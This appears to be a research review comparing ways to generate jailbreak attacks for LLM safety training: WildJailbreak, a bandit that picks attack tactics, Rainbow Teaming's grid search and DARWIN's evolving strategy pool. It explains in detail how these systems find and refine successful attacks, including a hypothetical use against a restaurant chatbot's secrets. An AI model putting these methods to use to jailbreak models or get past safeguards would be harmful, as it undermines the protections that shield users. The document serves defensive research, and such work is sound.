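| WildJailbreak examples | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
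| 20,000 | 4.4% | 23.0% | 4.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

The first 2,000 examples produced 90% of the total improvement on the WildJailbreak test but only 68% of the improvement on DAN, whose human-written templates took more data to defend against.

The attack success rate on DAN fell from 33.7% to 12.3% as the training sample grew from 2,000 to 40,000 examples. New tactics probably do not explain the improvement. The first 2,000 examples include 500 adversarial harmful prompts. If these average 4.5 tactics each, drawn evenly from 500 clusters, they would already cover nearly every cluster. The larger samples added new wordings, combinations and harmful requests. The drop counts against the flattening prediction that further amplification should barely help.

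The gains on DAN seem to stop at about 40,000 examples. The ASR was 12.3% with 40,000 examples, 14.3% with 60,000 and 14.0% with the 200,000 used in the main experiment, while the ASR on the WildJailbreak test kept falling. The DAN test has only 300 prompts, so chance could move any of its figures by about four percentage points in either direction. Still, there is no sign in the results that five times as much data from the same 500 clusters made the model safer against human templates.

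### The gap between 1.7% and 14.0%

After the full training, about 34 of the 2,000 attacks in the WildJailbreak test still worked, compared with 42 of the 300 DAN prompts. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, and differences in the harmful requests are unlikely to explain it, since both tests used requests from HarmBench. The DAN prompts weren't more effective to begin with either, since they worked 66.0% of the time on the model without safety data, slightly less often than the synthetic WildJailbreak attacks.

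The WildJailbreak test is fairly hard. The team produced about 12,000 candidate attacks and kept only those that worked on at least one of several weaker models. They also replaced common openings such as "Imagine you are" with synonyms. But they built the attacks the same way as the training data, combining one to five tactics from the same 500 clusters. GPT-4's ASR on this test was 29.5% to 38.6%, depending on the version. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 1.7%, but it has presumably just become very good at recognising one family of prompts, and few people would trust it over GPT-4 to resist an inventive attacker.

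Compared with the model trained without safety data, the model trained on WildJailbreak had 98% fewer successful attacks on the WildJailbreak test and 79% fewer on DAN. Most of the protection carried over from synthetic to human prompts, which supports the coverage prediction with respect to wording. The difference between the two reductions is a reasonable estimate of how much protection is lost by training on the generators' versions. This loss can't be divided among separate causes, because DAN templates differ from WildJailbreak prompts in length, layout, wording and combinations of tactics at once.

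The 14.0% figure is also weak evidence of how the model would handle a new tactic, because training probably exposed the model to the ideas behind DAN, though not to the human phrasing. DAN templates were already popular when people wrote the conversations in the two chat logs, and some users probably pasted them in. DAN's ideas, such as a character with no restrictions, are also close to the role play and fictional characters that dominate the mined tactics.

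### The missing control

The experiments show that WildJailbreak works, but they don't show that the human tactics are the reason. Any large set of disguised requests, with good refusals and harmless lookalikes, might have done as well. None of the published runs tests this. A test would require a second dataset of the same size, with the same vanilla prompts, generators, filters and answers, but with Mixtral and GPT-4 disguising the requests using tactics of their own.

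If a model trained on that second dataset also had an ASR of about 14% on DAN, mining the chat logs would have added little. If its ASR stayed near the 43.7% of the vanilla-only model, the human tactics would account for most of the improvement. Either result seems possible. The tactics may matter less than they appear to, because much of the improvement came early. The ASR on DAN was 57.7% with 2,000 vanilla examples and 33.7% with 2,000 examples from all four parts. A model that improves so much after seeing 500 disguised harmful prompts may mainly be learning to refuse harmful requests even when they are disguised, and a generator could probably teach that without human help. But PAIR's attacks contained fewer kinds of tactic than the human templates did, so a generator working alone might miss more of them.

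### Does WildGuard's ablation fill the gap?

Rao and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of human and synthetic data with WildGuard, a guardrail from an overlapping team, by retraining it with each data source removed in turn. Synthetic adversarial prompts made with WildTeaming account for 40,356 of its training items.

Removing the synthetic adversarial items lowered the average F1 score on five public tests of harmful prompts from 86.1 to 84.6. Removing the real prompts instead lowered it to 83.9, although there were only 1,888 of them, compared with 40,356 synthetic items. Nearly all of the drop from removing the real prompts came from ToxicChat, which tests ordinary traffic more than jailbreaks. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuard's own test set, removing the real prompts lowered the score by only 0.9 points, compared with about 8 for the synthetic items.

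The ablation doesn't show whether human tactics are better seeds than a model's own ideas, because neither run replaces one with the other. WildGuard trained without the real prompts still learns from human tactics, because the synthetic prompts contain them. Removing the synthetic adversarial prompts takes away the tactics, the generators' wording and almost half of the training set at once.

Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard as a filter for a chat model that had not trained on WildJailbreak. The filter cut the ASR on the WildJailbreak test from 79.8% to 2.4%, while Llama Guard 2 cut it only to 53.1%. A model fine-tuned on WildJailbreak had an ASR of 2.3% with no filter, so a developer who can't retrain a model can get similar protection from a guardrail. Like the 1.7%, though, this result is limited as evidence about new attacks, because the guardrail's adversarial training data and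 the test prompts both came from WildTeaming.

### How later projects have used the data

By the end of 2024, WildJailbreak and WildGuard were standard tools. *Tulu 3 (2024)*, a report on a family of open models, calls both popular training datasets, but uses WildJailbreak's test prompts for evaluation and WildGuard's model to check the answers. Six models with around 8 billion parameters scored between 50.7 and 86.7 out of 100. A model trained on WildJailbreak would have an advantage in such a comparison. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* recommends excluding test prompts too similar to WildGuard's training data when reporting WildJailbreak scores.

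WildJailbreak has stayed in use as training data for longer than the models it was built for. *ReSI* (2026) draws safety training data from it, as do Olmo 3 and *Safety Mid-Training*. *ReSI* labels the WildJailbreak test "in-distribution", which is the right way to read a score on it. WildGuard's data is also still in use. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained one of three versions of its guardrail on that data, with added labels for the words that make a prompt unsafe.

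Some projects use WildJailbreak's vanilla prompts but not the human tactics mined from its chat logs. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, because they think defences trained on fixed datasets fall behind as attacks change. The attacker writes its own disguises for 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless vanilla prompts from WildJailbreak. It first learns the basics from another dataset, SorryBench, which has 8,800 adversarial prompts based on 20 rewriting strategies.

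## Choosing tactics by past success instead of at random

WildTeaming draws its tactics at random, so it tries tactics that a target resists as often as tactics that work. Zymet and colleagues at Capital One replaced the random draw with a small program that learns from the result of each attack. Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, greatly raises the success rate but somewhat reduces variety.

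The method reuses 50,500 vanilla harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming. Only the tactics came from real users, although Zymet and colleagues describe both sets as crowdsourced. Many of the tactics are variants of the same trick.

Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible attacks (50,000 × 13,000 × 13,000, counting each pair of tactics in both orders). The main experiments used one tactic per attack, which still allows about 672 million combinations. A run of 10,000 attacks can cover about one in 67,000 of them.

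### How the program picks a combination

Programs of this kind are called bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates can play the one that has paid best so far, which is called exploitation, or try others in case one is better, which is called exploration. Exploration uses coins that the gambler could have spent on the machine with the best record.

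Here each combination of a request and a tactic is a machine, and there are far too many to try. The bandit therefore has to estimate how well an untried combination would work from the results of similar ones. Each attack involves six steps:

1. **Embed the texts.** An embedding model has already turned every request and tactic into 768 numbers, and a second program has compressed these to 10. A combination is therefore a list of 20 numbers, and combinations with similar meanings have similar lists.
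2. **Draw candidates.** The program picks 500 combinations at random.
3. **Score them.** A small neural network with 2,201 adjustable weights predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each candidate from a bell curve centred on the prediction. The more uncertain the prediction, the wider the curve.
4. **Attack.** The candidate with the highest score goes to Mixtral, which writes the jailbreak. The target answers, and Llama Guard 2 judges whether the answer is harmful. If WildTeaming's off-topic pruner rejects the draft, the program starts again with a new combination.
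5. **Update.** The program adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions better match the results so far.
6. **Block successes.** If the attack worked, the program never uses that exact combination again.

The random scores in step 3 make the program explore. Suppose one candidate has a predicted success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another has a predicted rate of 40% with a standard deviation of 30 points. A program that always chose the higher prediction would never test the second candidate. With random scores, the second candidate scores higher than the first about 37% of the time. If similar combinations then keep failing, its predicted rate falls, its standard deviation shrinks, and the program picks it less often.

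### One parameter for exploration and exploitation

A parameter called λ (lambda) controls how quickly the curves narrow. In the version that Zymet and colleagues ran, the variance of a candidate's score (the square of its standard deviation) works out to:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{1 + S_j/\lambda}$$

Here g_j is how strongly the prediction for this candidate depends on weight j, and S_j is the sum of the squared g_j values for the combinations already tried. At the start every S_j is zero, so λ makes no difference. When S_j reaches 1, weight j's share of the variance has fallen to half its starting value if λ is 1, but to about 1% of it if λ is 0.01. Reducing the variance to 1% reduces the standard deviation to a tenth, and with curves that narrow, the second candidate in the example would win only about once in 2,000 draws.

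Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with two settings. The exploratory "subtle" setting used a λ of 1 for all targets. The exploiting "aggressive" setting used 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for two larger Llama models. With a λ of 0.01, the success rate on Mistral-7B reached about 78% by the end of a run, but the program repeated requests so often that the team chose 0.1 for that model.

### Success rates

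The table gives the ASR over 10,000 single attacks.

| Target | Random | Exploratory | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Choosing tactics by past success helped most on Llama-3-70B, the most resistant target, where the exploiting setting produced about five times as many successful attacks as random choice. An exploiting run took 10 to 12 hours, about as long as a random one. At these rates, collecting 82,728 successful attacks on Llama-3-70B, the number of adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, would take about 18 exploiting runs or 94 random ones.

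However, the successes vary in seriousness. In the exploratory run on Llama-3-70B, the largest group of successful requests (23.6%) concerned mental health, and another 14.5% were for medical misinformation. The exploiting run concentrated even more on health. One sample request is for the model to agree that exercise can replace therapy, and its success counts as much towards the ASR as getting instructions for making a drug. If the judge, Llama Guard 2, wrongly flags harmless answers on some topic, the program will choose that topic more often.

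A second test used a different judge and 400 requests from HarmBench. The program, already trained in the exploiting setting, could choose only the tactic and had up to 150 tries per request. It succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds its own library of tactics, had scored 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively, in an earlier study.

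The test did not include random choice as a comparison, so the result is hard to interpret. With 150 independent tries, a method that succeeds on only 1.8% of tries for each request would also reach about 93%. Random choice might therefore have scored well too.

### What each setting cost in variety

The next table covers only successful attacks. Its similarity columns give the average embedding similarity between attacks and between the requests behind them, so lower values mean more variety.

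| Target and setting | Different requests | Different tactics | Attack similarity | Request similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, random | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.271 | 0.168 |
| Mistral-7B, exploratory | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.270 | 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B, exploiting | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.336 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3-70B, random | 864 | 876 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3-70B, exploratory | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 | 0.152 |
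| Llama-3-70B, exploiting | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, random | 1,763 | 1,696 | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, exploratory | 2,240 | 2,136 | 0.269 | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, exploiting | 1,900 | 3,435 | 0.353 | 0.240 |

The reported count of 876 different tactics for random choice on Llama-3-70B looks like a copying mistake. It is the same as the number of successes, but 876 random draws from 13,311 tactics should include about 28 repeats.

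Both settings succeeded with more distinct requests and tactics than random choice did, but they also had more successes overall. If the exploiting run on Llama-3-70B had drawn its 4,500 successful combinations at random, they would have contained about 4,300 distinct requests and 3,800 distinct tactics. The actual counts were 24% and 77% of those numbers. Across the three targets, the exploiting setting produced 24% to 49% of the distinct requests expected from random draws and 75% to 88% of the distinct tactics. The exploratory setting produced 86% to 93% of the requests and 91% to 97% of the tactics. Exploitation therefore reduced the variety of requests much more than the variety of tactics.

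The similarity scores mostly reflect the same loss of variety in requests. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the strategy lowered embedding similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. In the exploiting runs, attack similarity rose by about as much as request similarity did, so the narrower range of requests could account for nearly all of the increase.

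The loss of variety also grew during the run on Mistral-7B. Among the first 500 successes in the exploiting setting, attack similarity was 0.258, about the same as for random choice. It had reached 0.417 by the end, with no sign of levelling off. On Llama-3-70B it was already 0.340 among the first 300 successes and stayed between 0.337 and 0.373 after that. The exploratory setting showed no such trend on either target. A team using the exploiting setting could limit the loss of variety by stopping early and restarting with a fresh network.

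### Did the choice of tactic matter?

Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets are guarded against particular kinds of request but not necessarily against particular kinds of tactic. Their random runs support this, since some requests were evidently much easier to get answered than others, while most tactics seem to have worked about equally well. If all tactics and all requests had been equally likely to succeed, the 2,521 random successes on Mistral-7B should have included about 224 repeated tactics and about 62 repeated requests. They included 228 repeated tactics and 113 repeated requests. On Llama-3.3-70B, requests again repeated about twice as often as expected, and tactics only slightly more often than expected.

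One possible explanation is that the targets are about equally vulnerable to thousands of different tactics. The other is that Mixtral may turn different tactics into similar prompts, so the program's choice of tactic would hardly matter. The second explanation fits the flattening prediction.

The three sample attacks that Zymet and colleagues print offer a little evidence for flattening. Two present the request as academic research, and two dictate how the answer should begin, although neither trick appears in the assigned tactics. One was supposed to use coded language but contains no obvious code. Mixtral or the wording of its instructions may have introduced the extra tricks. Three examples can't show how often this happens, but the table above counts the assigned tactics, not those in the finished attacks.

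### Do combined tactics reinforce each other?

Zymet and colleagues also ran the experiment with three tactics per attack. With random choice, using three tactics instead of one did not raise the ASR. On Mistral-7B it was 25.0% with three tactics and 25.2% with one, and on Llama-3.3-70B it was 17.7% with three and 18.3% with one.

This seems to contradict WildTeaming's own test, in which the score kept rising up to four tactics. But that score rewarded distinct successes, and extra tactics vary the wording, so more successes count as distinct even if each attack is no more likely to work. The two studies also used different targets, and WildTeaming had its low-risk pruner on.

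Other evidence also suggests that tactics rarely reinforce each other. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026) tested ordered pairs of tactics on three models. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of pairs kept both tactics recognisable and worked better than either tactic alone, and no pair did so on all three. In many of the other pairs, one tactic weakened or erased the other. They applied the tactics one after the other, whereas WildTeaming prompts the generator to blend them, so blended pairs may do better.

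The figure of 8 trillion combinations is therefore a poor guide to how many useful attacks the material contains. In most pairs, the second tactic probably changes the attack's wording but not whether it works.

Extra tactics did help preserve variety when the program chose them. On Llama-3.3-70B, going from one tactic to three in the exploiting setting lowered the ASR from 55.8% to 37.1%, but the successes covered 2,725 different requests instead of 1,900, and request similarity fell from 0.240 to 0.170. The ASR was still about twice that of random choice, with nearly the same request similarity. On Mistral-7B, three tactics gave an ASR of 54.1% and 3,663 different requests, but this isn't directly comparable with the one-tactic run because the team used a lower λ.

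### Moving to another target

To test whether the program had learned something general, Zymet and colleagues trained it on one target for 10,000 attacks, froze it, and used it for 5,000 attacks on another. The last column repeats the ASR of a program trained on the second target.

| Trained on → used on | Setting | ASR | Attack similarity | Request similarity | ASR when trained on the same target |
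|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | Exploratory | 18.4% | 0.265 | 0.155 | 15.5% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | Exploiting | 25.4% | 0.364 | 0.266 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | Exploratory | 31.2% | 0.280 | 0.153 | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | Exploiting | 55.5% | 0.332 | 0.197 | 56.7% |

All four transferred programs beat random choice, which scored 8.8% on Llama-3-70B and 25.2% on Mistral-7B. The comparison with the last column slightly favors the transferred programs, because the figures in that column include early attacks, made before the program had learned much. This may be why the exploratory program did better on Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B than after training on Llama-3-70B itself.

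In the exploiting setting, combinations that beat Llama-3-70B nearly all carried over to the weaker Mistral-7B. When the program applied what it had learned about Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B, it kept less than half of its advantage over random choice. Some of what did carry over may have little to do with either target. Mixtral wrote the attacks and Llama Guard 2 judged them in every run, so the program could also have learned which requests Mixtral disguises well and which answers Llama Guard 2 tends to flag.

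Results specific to one model are useful to a developer who wants to know where that model is weak. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a system that uses a bandit algorithm to choose between attack styles, and recommends looking at the chosen styles to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But a training set shared by several models needs attacks that are less specific to one of them.

### Rare human tactics

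Selection increased the number of human tactics that appeared in successful attacks. The exploiting run on Mistral-7B succeeded with 4,068 of the 13,311 tactics, compared with 2,293 for random choice. A team that trains only on successful attacks would therefore start with more of the catalogue if it used selection. These numbers make it hard to argue that selection discards human tactics wholesale.

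They don't show what happened to the rare tactics, though. Each tactic appeared among the 500 candidates about 376 times in a run, so even the most unusual had many chances to be chosen. To be chosen, a tactic needed a predicted success rate that was high or very uncertain. But all the tactics share the same 2,201 weights, so every attack that uses role play also reduces the estimated uncertainty of unrelated tactics. With a low λ, an unusual tactic could lose most of its chance of being explored before the program had tried anything like it.

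In the exploratory run on Llama-3-70B, four of the nine published families of successful tactics accounted for 89% of the total: fictional framing (30.8%), role play (26.7%), obfuscation (22.3%) and false justifications (9.3%). Without the same breakdown for all 13,311 tactics, it is impossible to tell whether selection caused this concentration or it was already present in the chat logs. The grouping method also required at least 15 similar tactics per family, so a trick that only a few users had thought of would not have formed its own family.

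Choosing tactics by past success excludes those that fail against the current target, including some that would work on a different model or a later version of the same one. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a new strategy to its pool only if the strategy's success rate passes a set threshold and it isn't too similar to one already there. WildJailbreak's filters had no such requirement.

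The right balance depends on what the attacks are for. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) warns that a system pushed to find more weaknesses may rely on a few very effective strategies, and suggests prioritizing diversity when the prompts are for safety training. On that advice, the exploratory setting is better for a training set, even though it finds fewer successful attacks. Rewarding variety directly may avoid some of this trade-off. Song and colleagues found that an attacker trained only to succeed tends to repeat itself, and that adding a reward for variety, given only when an attack works, produced more distinct successful strategies without making the attacker less effective.

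Zymet and colleagues present their method as a way to build safety training sets, but they measured only the attacks and did not use them to train a safer model. An obvious experiment would train three copies of a model on equal numbers of successful attacks from the random, exploratory and exploiting runs, then attack all three with human tactics left out of every run. The exploiting data might protect best against the tactics it contains, because it concentrates on the model's known weaknesses. It could also leave the model open to a rare trick the program never tried.

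## Mutating seeds and keeping the best: Rainbow Teaming and DARWIN

Zymet and colleagues' bandit chooses among human tactics but never changes them. In an evolutionary method, a generator alters an existing attack, a test compares the new version with competing attacks, and the winner becomes the starting point for further changes. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, evolves individual prompts within a fixed list of attack styles, while DARWIN, from July 2026, evolves the list of styles.

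### A grid of risks and styles

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. The team crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, with ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation. This made a grid of 100 cells, each storing one prompt.

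In the main safety experiments, the generator, Llama 2 70B, wrote the first prompts from the risk categories alone, without any human jailbreaks. People supplied the ten attack styles and some handwritten examples of each, so the seeds in this system are tactics.

One round of the search has five steps:

1. Choose a stored prompt at random.
2. Choose a cell for the new prompt, preferring cells whose current prompt is weak.
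3. Have the generator rewrite the stored prompt twice, once for the new cell's risk category and once for its style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the stored prompt.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt received. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

In step 2, the probability of choosing cell z depends on a score F(z), which is the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the cell's current prompt drew an unsafe answer:

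$$p(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}$$

The team set t to 0.1, which makes the preference for weak cells very strong. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose an attacker uses this search on the restaurant chatbot, with three secrets and three styles. The table gives made-up scores for the nine stored prompts.

| | Role play | Misspellings | Emotional manipulation |
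|---|---|---|---|
| Sauce recipe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Supplier list | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Staff wages | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The search aims 46% of new prompts at the weakest cell, the supplier list with misspellings. It picks the strongest, the recipe with role play, about once in 6,500 draws. To turn the story of the old cook into a prompt for the weakest cell, the generator first changes the subject from the sauce to the suppliers and then adds misspellings. The new prompt replaces the cell's current prompt if it gets the chatbot to reveal more.

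A search for the single most effective attack might soon produce only role-play stories about cooks. In this grid, role play has only three cells, so the search has to keep looking for attacks in the other two styles.

But the grid also keeps out new styles. It has no column, for example, for the trick of stating a deliberately wrong recipe so that the chatbot corrects it. If the generator produced that trick by chance while writing a misspelled prompt, the search would file it under misspellings, and a more effective misspelled prompt could later replace it. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories among the method's limitations. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a successor that stores several prompts per cell. It produced 10,418 distinct prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the original method, but storing more prompts per cell doesn't add columns for new styles.

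### How much variety the grid guarantees

The grid doesn't guarantee varied prompts either, because one prompt can use several styles. A strong role-play prompt with a few misspellings could win in both the role-play and misspellings columns. No classifier checks that a prompt has the style of its cell, and the judge is given only the answers.

The similarity filter in step 4 is essential for keeping the prompts varied. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the ASR rose from 92% to 99% on Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model with fairly strict safety training. But self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79, which means the prompts became less varied. The search had begun to copy its most effective prompts from cell to cell. The filter prevented much of this copying by discarding only about 24% of the rewritten prompts.

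With the filter on, the method does seem to produce more varied text from the same generator. On a shared set of 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard test, its prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for PAIR, which also used Llama 2 70B as its generator. A lower score means the prompts have less wording in common. The variety of a generator's output evidently depends a good deal on its instructions, and ten styles chosen by people can counteract some of the sameness. But self-BLEU measures only shared wording, so it can't show whether all ten styles are still present in the finished prompts.

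Producing this variety takes a lot of computation. A run lasts 2,000 rounds with batches of 16 to 32 prompts, so it generates between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates to fill 100 cells. Each run took about two days on a large computing cluster. The 92% figure means that the search eventually found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 cells, not that 92% of attempts succeeded.

### Llama 2 before and after training

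To make a training set, the team ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the 7B model on the prompts from 12 runs and tested it on the 300 from the other three. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the refusals.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR, held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
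| ASR, PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| ASR, new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |

GPT-4 judged that one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked. Those prompts came from the same styles, handwritten examples and generator as the training data, so they tested little beyond new wording.

PAIR is the only attack tested from outside the training distribution. The drop in its success rate to zero is encouraging, and Samvelyan and colleagues present it as evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks. But PAIR rarely succeeded against this model even before the training, so the test was unlikely to reveal a remaining weakness. PAIR also starts from a model's own ideas, so it is a poor substitute for an inventive person.

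The new search is the most informative test because it could find weaknesses that remained after training, while the held-out prompts exploited weaknesses of the old model. The held-out prompts had almost stopped working, but the new search found working prompts for 39% of the grid using the same ten styles. Training on a hundred or so examples of a style evidently doesn't protect against every prompt in that style, even when the same generator writes the attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and training to reduce the 39%, but they did not test this.

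Because the training set contained only harmful prompts, the model may also have become too cautious. The small changes in its general knowledge and mathematics scores don't rule this out, since those tests contain no harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. In the WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of such requests.

Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that developers have also used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, which Meta built into Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. A developer with a collection of human-written attacks can load them into the grid as starting prompts, as Samvelyan and colleagues did in a side experiment with one of Anthropic's public safety datasets. Human prompts might introduce wording that the generator would not produce, though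 the search would still steer them towards the ten listed styles.

### DARWIN: a list of strategies that grows

DARWIN, by Qi and colleagues at Zhejiang University and three other institutions, removes the limit on the number of styles. It keeps a pool of strategies, which are tactics written as reusable templates, and grows the pool from 50 seeds to 200.

The system gets new candidate strategies in three ways. It collects some from public sources, including technical documents, community discussions and safety reports. It creates others by combining strong existing strategies (crossover) or changing one of them (mutation). It also revises strategies after failed attacks, using the target's refusal to work out what went wrong.

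The system then discards any candidate whose embedding similarity to an existing strategy exceeds 0.80. It tests each remaining candidate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using a fixed set of harmful requests, and admits it only if the ASR is at least 80%.

Collecting tactics from outside sources is the obvious way to find new human ideas, because it can pick up a trick that someone posted last week. Mutation is less likely to produce new ideas, since many of the 15 mutation operators the team wrote are well-known tactics. One moves the request into a fictional universe, another turns it into academic history, and a third changes the apparent authority of the speaker. Applying the fiction operator to a strategy that relies on urgency combines two old tactics in a new way. Something more original could appear after several rounds, but it would have to come from Mistral-7B, the small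 model that writes the new strategies.

The paper does not say how many of the 150 added strategies came from each route. It does include an experiment that removes parts of the system one at a time, with each version starting from the same 50 strategies. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which the attacker succeeded within 60 tries.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
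| Full system | 93.7% | 78.2% |
| Without outside collection | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Without crossover and mutation | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Without revision after failures | 81.0% | 59.0% |
| Without learned selection of strategies | 84.5% | 65.0% |

Outside collection seems to matter most, but its lead over crossover and mutation is only 2.7 points on GPT-5.5 and 4.5 on Claude, small enough to be chance. The four losses on Claude add up to 80.3 points, more than the full system's score, so the parts evidently depend on one another and the losses don't measure each part's separate contribution.

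In another comparison, the attacker chose at random from 200 strategies, all collected from outside sources. It succeeded on 25.2% of requests against Claude, compared with 78.2% for DARWIN. DARWIN also learns which strategies to choose, so the 53-point gap reflects both the quality of the pool and how well the attacker selects from it. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that human tactics need a lot of refinement before they work on a current model. Neither experiment measures how many different ideas the pool contains.

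### Admission by one small model

The admission test keeps useless strategies out of the pool, but because it relies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it can also exclude strategies that only a more capable model could follow. WildTeaming's filter, which also used a 7-billion-parameter model, has the same limitation.

The 80% threshold makes the test stricter. A strategy that works on nearly every fraud request but on nothing else would not pass, although a safety team would want to train on it. A strategy that is weak alone but useful as the second step in a sequence would not pass either, even though DARWIN combines up to three strategies per attack.

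Success on an easy target also doesn't reliably predict success on a hard one. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts evolved against Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B and 10% on Llama 3 8B, while prompts evolved against Llama 3 worked 82% of the time on Mistral. If DARWIN's strategies behave similarly, testing them on a stricter model would be a better way to choose which to keep.

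Relying on one model's verdict also risks tailoring the prompts to that model. In another experiment, Rainbow Teaming replaced its judge with Llama Guard's score, and the search found prompts that did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4. A pool that evolves through repeated tests on one Qwen model could drift towards that model's peculiarities in the same way.

DARWIN's high success rates on GPT-5.5 and Claude show that this drift hasn't made the pool useless, but they don't measure how many effective strategies the test excluded. Qi and colleagues could check by running the rejected strategies on several larger models and counting how many work. Admitting any strategy that succeeds on at least one of those models would be a simple improvement, though it would require more testing.

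A team can also collect tactics from attacks on the real target. In *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each finished conversation with a protected chatbot and adds a tactic to the library only if it differs enough from those already there.

### How the guardrail did on unfamiliar attacks

Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's attacks to improve Qwen3Guard over 20 rounds of training. In each round, DARWIN disguised harmful and harmless requests, with up to 20 attempts per request to make the current guardrail misclassify it. The guardrail then trained on the disguised requests and their plain versions. The harmful requests came from the vanilla part of WildJailbreak.

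The training set was surprisingly small. Each round had 500 examples, including only 25 disguised harmful requests. Across all rounds, the guardrail trained on 500 such requests, compared with 82,728 in WildJailbreak. The comparison isn't quite fair because Qwen3Guard had already trained on more than a million samples, but the result suggests that a well-trained guardrail can learn from a few hundred attacks aimed at its current mistakes.

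Across nine public tests, the average share of harmful prompts the guardrail caught rose from 84.7% to 95.0%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks people had posted online, it rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. This is a good sign that the guardrail can handle attacks worded by people, though both DARWIN and Qwen3Guard have probably already been exposed to the popular tricks in such collections.

Harmless training examples were again important. The finished guardrail allowed 80.0% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which resemble the benchmark's harmful ones. It allowed 59.0% when the team trained it without disguising the harmless requests, and 25.0% when they left those requests out.

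The team also ran a test that withheld whole tactics, which WildJailbreak lacks. They set aside several families of attack, defined by how the attacks work rather than how they are worded, and kept them out of strategy development and guardrail training. They then applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests, removed any prompts that had lost their original intent, and tested every guardrail on the same remaining prompts.

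| Guardrail | Share of held-out attacks missed |
|---|---|
| DARWIN, at the 50-strategy stage | 54% |
| DARWIN, at the 200-strategy stage | 26% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the current guardrail | 38% |
| Pool fixed at 50 strategies | 49% |

Training with the growing pool roughly halved the number of unfamiliar attacks the guardrail missed, compared with the 50-strategy stage, while training with a fixed pool brought little improvement. This supports the coverage prediction, since learning more tactics helped the guardrail catch tactics it hadn't seen. It also suggests that adding strategies helps more than generating more examples from the same 50. The support is only partial, because the guardrail still missed a quarter of unfamiliar attacks and is far from safe against them.

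The flattening prediction could also still be right, because DARWIN's additions mix new human seeds with amplification. Testing a version that grew to 200 strategies by mutation alone would separate the two effects, but the held-out test did not include one. DARWIN's usual generator, Mistral-7B, probably also generated the test prompts. If so, the tactics were new to the guardrail but the writing style was familiar. Some of the held-out families may also have appeared in Qwen3Guard's original training data. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that "unseen" refers only to their own pipeline.

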